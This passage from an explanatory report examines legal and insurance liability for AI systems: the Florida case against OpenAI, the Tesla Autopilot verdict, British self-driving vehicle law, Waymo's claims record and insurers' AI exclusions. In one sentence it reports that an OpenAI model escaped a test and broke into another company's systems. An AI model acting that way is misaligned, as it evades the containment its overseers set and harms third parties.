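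If ChatGPT is a product and its design is defective, OpenAI can owe the victims damages even though nobody at the company had heard of Ikner. Florida law is relatively favorable to plaintiffs in such cases. The state's Supreme Court held in 2015 that a plaintiff can show a design defect by proving that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without meeting the "risk-utility" test that many other states use. The state's suit relies on both tests.

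Joshi argues that ChatGPT is a product because OpenAI calls it one on its website, sells it to the general public and supplies the same version to everybody. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a product, and older decisions give that position some support. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat a book about mushrooms as a defective product, although two readers who relied on it had eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the physical book from the ideas in it.

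Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible product. On 21 May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. She allowed claims about the app's design, as distinct from the ideas it expressed, and was not prepared at that stage to call the chatbot's output speech. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records that she later refused to let the company appeal immediately.

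Her ruling does not bind the judges in the FSU cases, but her distinction seems workable. The answer about lunchtime was information, so suing over it is like suing over the mushroom book. Leaving out any system to detect where the conversation was heading was a design choice, like building a car without a seat-belt alarm. OpenAI can still argue that the gunman's decision to kill people was the real cause of the deaths.

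### The law Uthmeier proposed

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law that would let prosecutors charge a company when its AI system takes part in a crime. It would cover businesses that own, control or distribute the system, including any with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Making a system available to users in Florida would be enough for the law to apply to a company, according to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*.

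A "practical control" test creates sensible incentives, because it places responsibility on whoever can make the system safer. It could cover a firm that adapts another company's model and loosens its restrictions. It might also cover a parent company that sets its subsidiary's safety rules, without piercing the corporate veil. But the proposal also covers distributors, some of which may have little or no control over what a chatbot says.

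A convicted company could face fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of its business in Florida, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Suspension is probably the most serious threat, as it was for Cruise.

Uthmeier's office did not release the full text of the proposed law or say what a company would have to know or intend to be guilty. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* reported that nobody had drafted the text yet. The law's effect would depend mostly on that state-of-mind requirement. If prosecutors had to prove intent, the law would be nearly useless in a case like this one. If they had to prove nothing about the company's state of mind, OpenAI would be guilty whenever a user got criminal help from ChatGPT, however good its safeguards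 were, and would have a reason to refuse any question that mentions guns, including questions from hunters and crime novelists. A "gross breach" test like the one in Britain's 2007 Act would give companies a reason to take care.

Unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session, lawmakers will not consider the proposal before March 2027. No law they pass can apply retroactively to the FSU shooting.

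### Charging the executives

Uthmeier has acknowledged that "you can't lock up a company behind bars", and says his office is looking at how much OpenAI's executives knew and how involved they were. In the civil suit, the state wants Altman to pay personally, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features to release and ignored the risks. Limited liability would not protect him from that claim, since it concerns his own conduct.

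A criminal charge against an executive would be harder to prove. Prosecutors would need to show that the executive personally either intended to help a killer or acted recklessly enough to be guilty of manslaughter. Approving a product that hundreds of millions of people use safely is weak evidence of intent. It could be evidence of recklessness if the executive had read a specific warning about violent users and overruled the people who wanted to fix the problem.

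American law has a much stricter rule for a few kinds of business. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of a crime simply for failing to prevent a violation that he had the authority to prevent. The Supreme Court confirmed the doctrine in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. After inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him, he left the matter to subordinates he trusted. The inspectors later returned and found rodents again. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. Delegating the job is not a defense, though an executive can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

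The penalties are sometimes heavier. Two egg company executives, Jack and Peter DeCoster, were each sentenced to three months in prison after their eggs gave thousands of people salmonella in 2010. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, although the men had not admitted in their guilty pleas that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

Prosecutors mostly use the doctrine for minor offences under food, drug and environmental laws, and it would not let Florida charge Altman with homicide. Legislators could write a similar rule for AI companies, but Uthmeier's proposal, as he described it, targeted the companies themselves. Under such a rule, executives who might go to prison would have a strong reason to ask about safety before a launch, and they could not avoid liability by staying ignorant. But the rule can punish people for holding a job rather than for doing anything wrong, and it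 might make careful people unwilling to take charge of safety at an AI company. They would be less reluctant if the offence covered only specific duties, such as testing a model before release or acting on a written warning, because they would know in advance what the law required.

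## Damages against a company that can pay: the Tesla Autopilot verdict

James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general who is investigating OpenAI, asked a federal appeals court in July 2026 to throw out a $243 million verdict against Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury had found the carmaker partly to blame for a death in 2019, although the driver admitted that he had been reaching for his phone. Tesla can easily pay the whole sum, so limited liability and bankruptcy play no part in the case. The threat of damages should therefore give Tesla more reason to be careful than it would give a company that couldn't pay.

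### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, after dark with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. It limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died. Dillon Angulo, who was on a date with her, suffered serious injuries.

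McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that driving safely was his job and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) also records facts that hurt Tesla's case. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had shut off 23 times because he was not paying attention. He could turn it back on by pulling over, putting the car into park and driving off again, and he often did. Autopilot had already shut off once on this trip and was one warning away from doing so again.

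### The case for blaming the car

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and other limited-access roads, but the software let McGee switch it on where he was.

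The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. McGee had never read the manual, and a buyer who ignores a warning normally cannot base a claim on its wording. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the claim go to a jury anyway, because Tesla might have been at fault for putting the warnings in an electronic manual that was hard to use. She also thought the name "Autopilot" could mislead people. In Tesla's own surveys, many consumers believed the name meant the car could drive itself.

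Bloom dismissed two other claims. The victims could not sue over Tesla's exaggerated statements because they had not relied on those statements. Their lawyers had also suggested that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects rather than design defects. Bloom rejected this because nothing indicated that the software in McGee's car differed from Tesla's design.

Tesla's strongest defence was that the crash would have happened anyway. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that a car built to brake for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind might hit it.

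These are good answers to the complaint about braking, but not to the 23 shut-offs. Tesla could have used existing technology to make an inattentive driver wait longer before using Autopilot again, and its own records showed how McGee was using it. In December 2023, under pressure from the federal safety regulator, it added stronger warnings to about two million cars through a software update. A longer wait might not have saved Benavides Leon, though. The victims' experts conceded that people drop their phones in ordinary cars too.

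### The crash data Tesla could not find

After the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of data that could show what its sensors had detected and what the software had done. The victims' lawyers began asking for crash data in May 2023, and Tesla replied that it had never received the file. In October 2024 the two sides inspected the car's computer together. The victims' experts recovered the file and found that the car had sent it to Tesla, whose servers had held it since the crash.

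The lawyers accused Tesla of hiding the file and asked Bloom to rule against the company without a trial. In her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), she found that Tesla had been negligent but had not withheld the data on purpose, and she ordered it to pay the legal and expert costs. The jury still heard about the missing file, which Tesla called a prejudicial sideshow. Even if Tesla was only negligent, the victims still waited five and a half years after the crash for the best evidence of what the car had done, and many families would have settled or given up by then.

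### From $129 million to $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. Jurors awarded $59 million for the parents' loss of their daughter and $70 million for Angulo's injuries, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett.

| | Jury's total | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
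| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla owes only a third of the compensatory damages because in Florida each wrongdoer usually pays its own share. McGee will not pay the remaining $86 million because he had settled separately and was not a defendant, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). The victims were bystanders, which also mattered. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% to blame would collect nothing, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

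A Florida jury can award punitive damages against a carmaker only if there is clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom let the jury consider them partly because the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended, after a death in 2016, that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla had not done so, despite evidence that it could. Less than five months before the trial, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot death, and Tesla argues that Bloom should have followed that decision. She thought the victims in her case had stronger evidence of what Tesla knew.

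Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Based on the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla argues that the cap should be based only on its share of the compensatory damages, which would cut the punitive damages to $128 million and the total to about $170 million. It also argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than that share, which would reduce the total to $85 million.

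Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. Uthmeier and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia want it to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award.

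### Less than a day's revenue

Tesla's revenue in 2024, the last full year before the verdict, was about $97.7 billion, or $268 million a day. The award is less than one day's revenue and about 3% of that year's profit. The driverless van company, with $5 million in assets and a $10 million insurance policy, could have paid $15 million at most, about a third of the compensatory damages Tesla owes. Its victims could not realistically have hoped to collect punitive damages.

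A Florida jury may consider a company's wealth when it sets punitive damages, as long as the award would not ruin the company. The threat of punitive damages can therefore vary with a company's wealth, unlike the French fine of €225,000, which is the same for Airbus and a small charter airline.

Compensatory damages alone would give Tesla too little reason to prevent a crash like this one. The jury put the harm at $129 million, and Tesla's share is $42.6 million. With the punitive damages added, Tesla owes nearly twice the harm. That may sound excessive, but many victims never sue, and others settle for less or lose. If slightly more than half of such victims won awards on this scale and the rest got nothing, Tesla would pay about as much as the crashes cost. (Some legal scholars would go further and award punitive damages for near misses.)

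Tesla and its supporters reply that large awards discourage new safety features, since a carmaker that had never offered Autopilot would not have faced this lawsuit. This worry is reasonable if juries punish companies for failing to prevent every misuse, but less convincing when the complaint is that a company let people use a feature in places where it had told them not to in its own manual.

Before the trial, Tesla refused the victims' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Leaving aside legal fees and the effect on other cases, refusing made financial sense only if Tesla thought its chance of losing $243 million was below about 25%. Tesla has since settled other cases, including one in September 2026 (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026).

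### What insurance will not pay

Tesla states in its annual reports that it generally self-insures against product liability claims over its vehicles, so it will probably pay the award itself. Even a company with plenty of insurance might have to pay most of an award like this one, because many American states, including Florida, California and New York, do not let insurers cover punitive damages for the policyholder's own misconduct. Florida makes an exception when an employer is liable only because of what an employee did.

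The usual reason for barring insurance against punitive damages is that the wrongdoer should bear the punishment. In a 1962 case about a drunk driver, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an insurer paid the punitive damages, the cost would pass to other policyholders who had done nothing wrong. Two years later, Tennessee's highest court allowed such coverage. It doubted that a ban would make drivers more careful when the threat of criminal penalties had not, and it thought ordinary buyers would expect their policies to cover these damages.

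The ban on insuring punitive damages makes more sense for a company like Tesla, which has the money to pay and can change its product, than for a judgment-proof company, which has little more to lose from a large uninsured award. An insurer that had to pay the punitive damages would have a reason to inspect the company and charge more for reckless behaviour. The ban can also hurt victims. Their compensatory damages may still be insured, but when that cover runs out, one victim's punitive award can use up money that another needs for medical bills. Some large companies get around the ban by buying cover in places such as Bermuda, which weakens the punishment for the companies best able to pay.

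Criminal fines are usually uninsurable for the same reason, in both Britain and the United States. Insurers may still pay for a company's defence lawyers, at least until a conviction.

### Prosecuting the drivers

In December 2019 a Model S on Autopilot left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received probation. Texas authorities charged another Tesla driver with manslaughter in July 2026. No prosecutor appears to have charged Tesla itself over an Autopilot death, so the company has paid only in civil cases.

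Sometimes that is plainly the right result. A Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. It would be hard to convict a manufacturer of manslaughter on those facts.

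The Florida verdict makes it harder to assume that only drivers could be guilty of a crime. By awarding punitive damages, the jurors found that Tesla had been about as reckless as someone who commits manslaughter. A prosecutor would have to meet a higher standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt, and also satisfy the state's rules on attribution. But even without search warrants, the victims' lawyers gathered much of the evidence a prosecutor would need.

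### The European route

In the European Union, a victim like Angulo will soon find it easier to prove a case but will win less money. The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries have to put into national law, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which should avoid much of the American argument over whether a chatbot is one. Victims must prove a defect, their injury and a causal link between the two, but they don't have to prove carelessness. The manufacturer is also responsible for defects caused by later software updates under its control.

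The directive would have helped the victims with the missing crash data. If a manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Bloom refused to take that issue away from the jury because the victims had not shown bad faith, which the European presumption does not require. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

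The driver's mistakes would not reduce what Tesla owed a bystander, either. On the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would owe the full $129 million and could then try to recover part of it from McGee. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award far less than American juries for grief and pain. A rich manufacturer may therefore pay less in damages in Europe even if it loses more cases there.

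The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people who had to prove negligence, for example against a company that used an AI system carelessly but had not made it. Courts could have presumed that the carelessness caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Negligence claims of this kind therefore still depend on each country's own law. This matters less for car crashes, because several countries already hold a vehicle's keeper or insurer liable without proof of carelessness. It matters more for someone like a job applicant rejected by a biased program, whose loss the product directive does not cover.

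## Insuring self-driving cars: Britain's insurer-pays-first law and Waymo's claims record

Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, a motor insurer has to pay for a crash without proof of carelessness if the car was driving itself. Ordinary British motor insurance pays because the driver it covers is legally liable. If nobody was driving, an injured person would have to sue the manufacturer over a defect, as the victims in Key Largo sued Tesla. The Act instead makes the insurer itself liable to the injured person, and the insurer can then claim against the manufacturer.

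### One claim, from the crash to the manufacturer

Suppose the driverless van that mistook a sheet of plywood for a road sign was in Leeds, and the supermarket that hired it had insured it. The dead man's family claims £2 million. They have to show that the van was driving itself, meaning that nobody was controlling it or needed to monitor it, and that it at least partly caused the accident. They do not have to show that the software was flawed or that anyone was careless.

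The insurer cannot use a clause in the policy to cap what it pays for the death, though the law caps payments for property damage at £1.2 million per accident. If the man stepped off the kerb without looking, a court can reduce the award, as in any road accident. Judges normally set the reduction by comparing the victim's fault with the defendant's. A van cannot be at fault, so under the Act they treat its behaviour as the insurer's fault. If the judge puts a quarter of the blame on the man, his family receives £1.5 million.

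The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the family, such as the company that built the van and wrote its software. To do so, it must prove what the family would have had to prove, usually a defect or negligence. If it fails, or the van company has gone bankrupt, the insurer bears the loss and the family keeps its money. The risk that the van company can't pay a judgment therefore moves from the victims to an insurer, which can check the company's finances before it agrees to cover the van.

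If the van company had released an update that fixed the plywood problem a month earlier, and the supermarket had not installed it, the insurer would still have to pay the family in full. But it could recover the money from the supermarket, as far as the policy allows, if the van was unsafe without the update and the supermarket knew or should have known that.

The Act lets owners claim for injuries in their own cars even if they would otherwise have been the driver, which ordinary motor insurance usually does not. But it treats them more harshly than other people hurt in a crash. The policy can exclude injuries that result from the owner ignoring a safety-critical update or altering the software in a way the policy forbids. Owners also get nothing if the crash was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

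In principle, these rules make the supermarket pay if it fails to install an update and the van company pay if it fails to write one, but much depends on whether insurers sue. A case about defective software needs expert witnesses, who may cost more than a £20,000 claim is worth. If insurers absorb the small claims and raise premiums instead, the manufacturer suffers only when customers notice that its vans are expensive to insure. But an insurer that sees the same fault in fifty claims has a much better reason to sue than any one family would.

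The insurer would also need the crash data, which victims of Tesla crashes struggled to get. According to the British government's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, ministers are considering making companies share such data with insurers and keep it for 39 months. That covers the three years an injured person normally has to sue, plus three months to retrieve the data. The insurer most needs to know whether the car was driving itself, because the 2018 Act applies only if it was.

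### Who answers for how the car drives

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a licensing system and new crimes. Each vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company generally responsible for keeping it safe and legal on the road. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. Both companies must be in good financial standing, though the Act sets no amount. The government can suspend an authorisation if the vehicle breaks a traffic law, and a company with a large fleet would probably fear suspension more than a fine.

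Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge", and is not guilty of offences that result from how the car drives. A user who is reading when the car runs a red light is therefore not guilty of that offence, but a drunk user can still be charged with drink-driving. The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and they do not do so in time. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or users who tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to.

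This largely settles for Britain the question that Widen and Koopman wanted American legislatures to answer. The immunity would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of Uber's test car, because it covers only cars that do not need anyone to watch the road.

The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the government false or misleading information about the safety of its vehicles, or to withhold safety information it has to provide. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or knew the information was wrong. The company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions. A board that never checked its safety figures would struggle to prove that, so ignorance is less useful than it was to the ferry company's directors.

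The crime becomes more serious if someone dies or is badly injured. Prosecutors must show that accurate information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind then caused the harm. They do not have to prove that the regulator would have acted on the information or that the victim would have lived. The offence therefore avoids much of the argument over causation in the Flight 447 case, and it connects the deception to the deaths, which the fraud charge against Boeing did not. Cruise's false report would have counted only as the basic offence, since the woman was already injured when the company filed it.

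A company can only be fined, but individuals face up to five years in prison for the basic offence and 14 for the aggravated one. The government can require a company to nominate a person responsible for its safety information. That person is guilty of the basic offence along with the company unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. It seems all these people could receive the longer sentence, because it applies to anyone who has committed the basic offence. The nominated person could become another moral crumple zone if companies choose compliance officers who have no power over the engineers.

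### What is in force

The insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but they cover only vehicles on an official list. According to *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain*, that list was still empty in May 2026.

The government is bringing the 2024 Act into force in stages. Since January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Permits for driverless passenger services became available on 15 May 2026, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to the British public as "self-driving" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised it, though the restricted words do not include "Autopilot".

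The Act's provisions on authorised companies, the user's immunity and the crimes of withholding or falsifying safety information are not yet in force. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the rest of the Act. Until then, companies that want to run pilots without a safety driver must have their vehicles listed under the 2018 Act and insure them as it requires. The first driverless taxis in Britain should therefore come under the insurer-pays-first rule.

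London's first robotaxis, run by Uber and the British developer Wayve, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026. Every car has a licensed driver who is legally responsible for the whole journey. No operator in London had then completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). If one of these cars hits a pedestrian, its driver will be in much the same position as Vasquez.

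### Is California's $5 million enough?

American states mostly leave victims of driverless cars to sue under ordinary tort law, and require only that the company be able to pay claims up to a set amount. California requires a company that tests or deploys autonomous vehicles to have $5 million in insurance, a bond or its own funds. That is about 80 times the $60,000 of injury cover per accident that an ordinary California driver must carry. Florida requires $1 million for driverless taxi services, while Texas's 2017 law on automated vehicles required no more cover than for any other car.

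The required security of $5 million would cover most crashes, but not a bad one. Suppose a robotaxi runs into a bus queue, killing two people, paralysing a third and injuring four others less seriously. If the damages are $3 million for each death, $8 million for the paralysed victim and $500,000 for each of the others, the total is $16 million, more than three times the required security. Juries can award far more. The Florida jury in the Tesla case put the harm at $129 million for one death and one serious injury.

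The company owes any damages above the minimum. The minimum therefore hardly matters to the victims of a company as rich as Waymo, but it does matter if the operator has few other assets, like the New York taxi companies with their $10,000 policies. California's minimum has not changed since 2012, and it is the same for a company with 1,000 robotaxis as for one with five. Britain avoids this problem for deaths and injuries by not capping what the insurer owes.

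### Waymo's claims record

To set a fair premium, an insurer needs to know how often a driver causes accidents. Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), counted liability claims for damages over 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They estimated how many claims human drivers would have had over the same distance, using Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. The counts below come from Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024).

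| | Claims involving Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

The confidence intervals are rough calculations from the claim counts alone, and they assume that claims occur independently and that the human figures are exact. The interval for injuries is wide because Waymo had only two injury claims, and two more would have cut the reduction to 85%. Even at the unfavourable end of that interval, Waymo would have had less than a third as many injury claims as human drivers.

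The study also compared Waymo with cars from 2018 to 2021 that had driver-assistance features, a harder test than average drivers, many of whom drive old cars. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. An earlier study by the two companies found no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, according to Waymo (2023). Human drivers would have had about four over that distance, at the rate in the later study.

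Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the research as a "non-paid partnership", but both partners had something to gain from a good result, because Waymo wants cities to admit its cars and a reinsurer can earn money by covering them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, did a more independent study. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, as Safe Home Alabama (2026) reported in July. The institute counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police, including ones that other drivers may have caused, which could explain why it found a smaller reduction than the claims study did.

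An insurer can learn very little about deaths from the claims study, though a single death can cost it more than hundreds of dented doors. American drivers have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would probably have had none in the study's 25.3 million. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At the human rate, that distance would involve two or three deaths, which is still too few for a firm comparison.

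The record may not apply to other cities either. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found the American safety evidence unconvincing as a guide to London's complex roads. Insurers can allow for this with credibility weighting, a standard method that combines a driver's own record with a more general one. In London, an insurer might start by giving Waymo's American record a weight of 30% and the human record 70%. It would then expect about 19 injury claims per 25.3 million miles, compared with two based on Waymo's record alone and 26 based on the human record alone. As the cars built up a safe record in London, the insurer could give that record more weight and charge less.

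### When every car has the same fault

Robotaxis are about as easy to insure as any autonomous system is likely to be. They produce many small, similar losses, and the operator records every mile, so an insurer can calculate a claim rate. The same operator controls the whole fleet, so the insurer knows whose safety work to inspect and can charge that operator less if its claims fall.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 robotaxis, each with a 10% chance a year of causing a $50,000 claim. It expects 100 claims, costing $5 million. If the accidents are independent, the number of claims will nearly always fall between 80 and 120, so the insurer can charge a little over $5 million and be fairly sure of making a profit.

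Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a bad software update makes 200 of the cars each seriously injure one person before the company can stop the fleet. At $2.5 million per victim, that would cost $500 million. The average cost rises by only another $5 million a year, to $10 million, but if the update goes wrong, the insurer needs 50 years of premiums at once. Covering more cars that run the same software increases that loss instead of spreading the risk.

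A small version of this happened in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup at an odd angle, and a Waymo car misjudged where the pickup was going and hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car running the same software hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo later recalled the software.

If the 200 victims had to share California's $5 million, they would get $25,000 each. In Britain, the insurers would owe them full compensation and could then claim against the company responsible for the software. But if many insurers claimed at once, the company might not be able to pay them all. The requirement of good financial standing would then matter a great deal. In its call for evidence, the government asks how insurance could help companies meet it.

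Insurers could reduce the danger by requiring companies to release each update to a few cars first. If the bad update reached only ten of the 1,000 cars in its first week, it might injure two people instead of 200. An insurer can easily check whether a company does this, so it could offer a lower premium in return. But a gradual release catches only the faults that appear quickly. A flaw that matters only in snow could pass every check in July and be in the whole fleet by December, before the insurer had seen any claims from it.

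## Insuring AI companies: exclusions, new policies and what insurers can check

Insurers can count a robotaxi's crashes over millions of miles of fairly similar driving. Insurers have much less data on a general-purpose AI model, because the same model may summarise medical notes for one customer and write software for another, and nobody has to report most of its mistakes. In 2026 many American insurers sought permission to exclude such systems from ordinary business policies, while a few firms sold policies written specially for them.

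### Exclusions for generative AI

Most older business policies do not mention AI. Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure him. If the shop is liable, its general liability policy would probably pay, because nothing in the policy excludes the claim. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The law firm Fenwick compares it to "silent cyber", insurers' earlier exposure to hacking losses under policies that did not mention hacking. Insurers later excluded those losses and sold separate cyber insurance.

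Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO proposed new clauses to take effect on 1 January 2026, including exclusions for generative AI, human trafficking and punitive damages, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". That clearly includes a chatbot, but less clearly the driverless van's software, which sorts images into people and road signs.

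The broadest AI exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to policies that cover a company's products and finished work. Each insurer decides which, if any, to use.

According to *What construction companies should know*, an alert from the insurance broker Gallagher, the broadest exclusion may apply even when AI is only one cause of the harm. Suppose a builder asks a chatbot to check a scaffolding plan, an engineer approves the plan, and the scaffold collapses on a passer-by. The insurer could refuse to pay, even though a careful engineer would have caught the mistake.

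W. R. Berkley, another insurer, introduced a much wider exclusion in 2025 for policies that protect directors, professional advisers and the managers of benefit plans. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The insurer can therefore invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI was involved, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A director could then lose the insurer's help with legal costs even if the claim is baseless.

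More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and the news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. But an insurer may never use an exclusion it has permission for. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use them. Joe Lam, a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would rather charge extra for AI than lose customers over it.

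ISO's exclusions would remove one of the few kinds of cover that ordinary policies still provide for AI accidents. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published a table of 14 AI risks against eight kinds of business insurance. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded and only 13 as available. Many of the 90 would be excluded even without AI, since an employment policy, for example, isn't meant to cover a patent dispute. But the available combinations included bodily injury and physical damage under general and product liability policies, which ISO's forms let insurers exclude.

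Policies may also fail to cover harm caused by AI agents, programs that take actions instead of only producing answers. Some cyber and technology policies may cover misconduct by a "user" but define a user as an employee or contractor, so they might not pay for what an agent does. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Verisk confirmed the same month that it was drafting exclusions for agents.

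### Why insurers are nervous

Losses involving AI vary enormously in size. Air Canada had to pay a customer C$812 in 2024 after its chatbot gave him wrong information. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million that year to fraudsters who used AI to impersonate its executives. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The number of American lawsuits involving generative AI rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to Testudo, which sells AI insurance.

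Like a bad update to a robotaxi fleet, a faulty model could cause many losses at once, but they could occur in businesses that have nothing in common except the model, such as a hospital, a bank and a law firm. In November 2025 Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers cannot afford for one AI provider's mistake to turn into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

In 2025, the Geneva Association published a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

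### Policies written for AI

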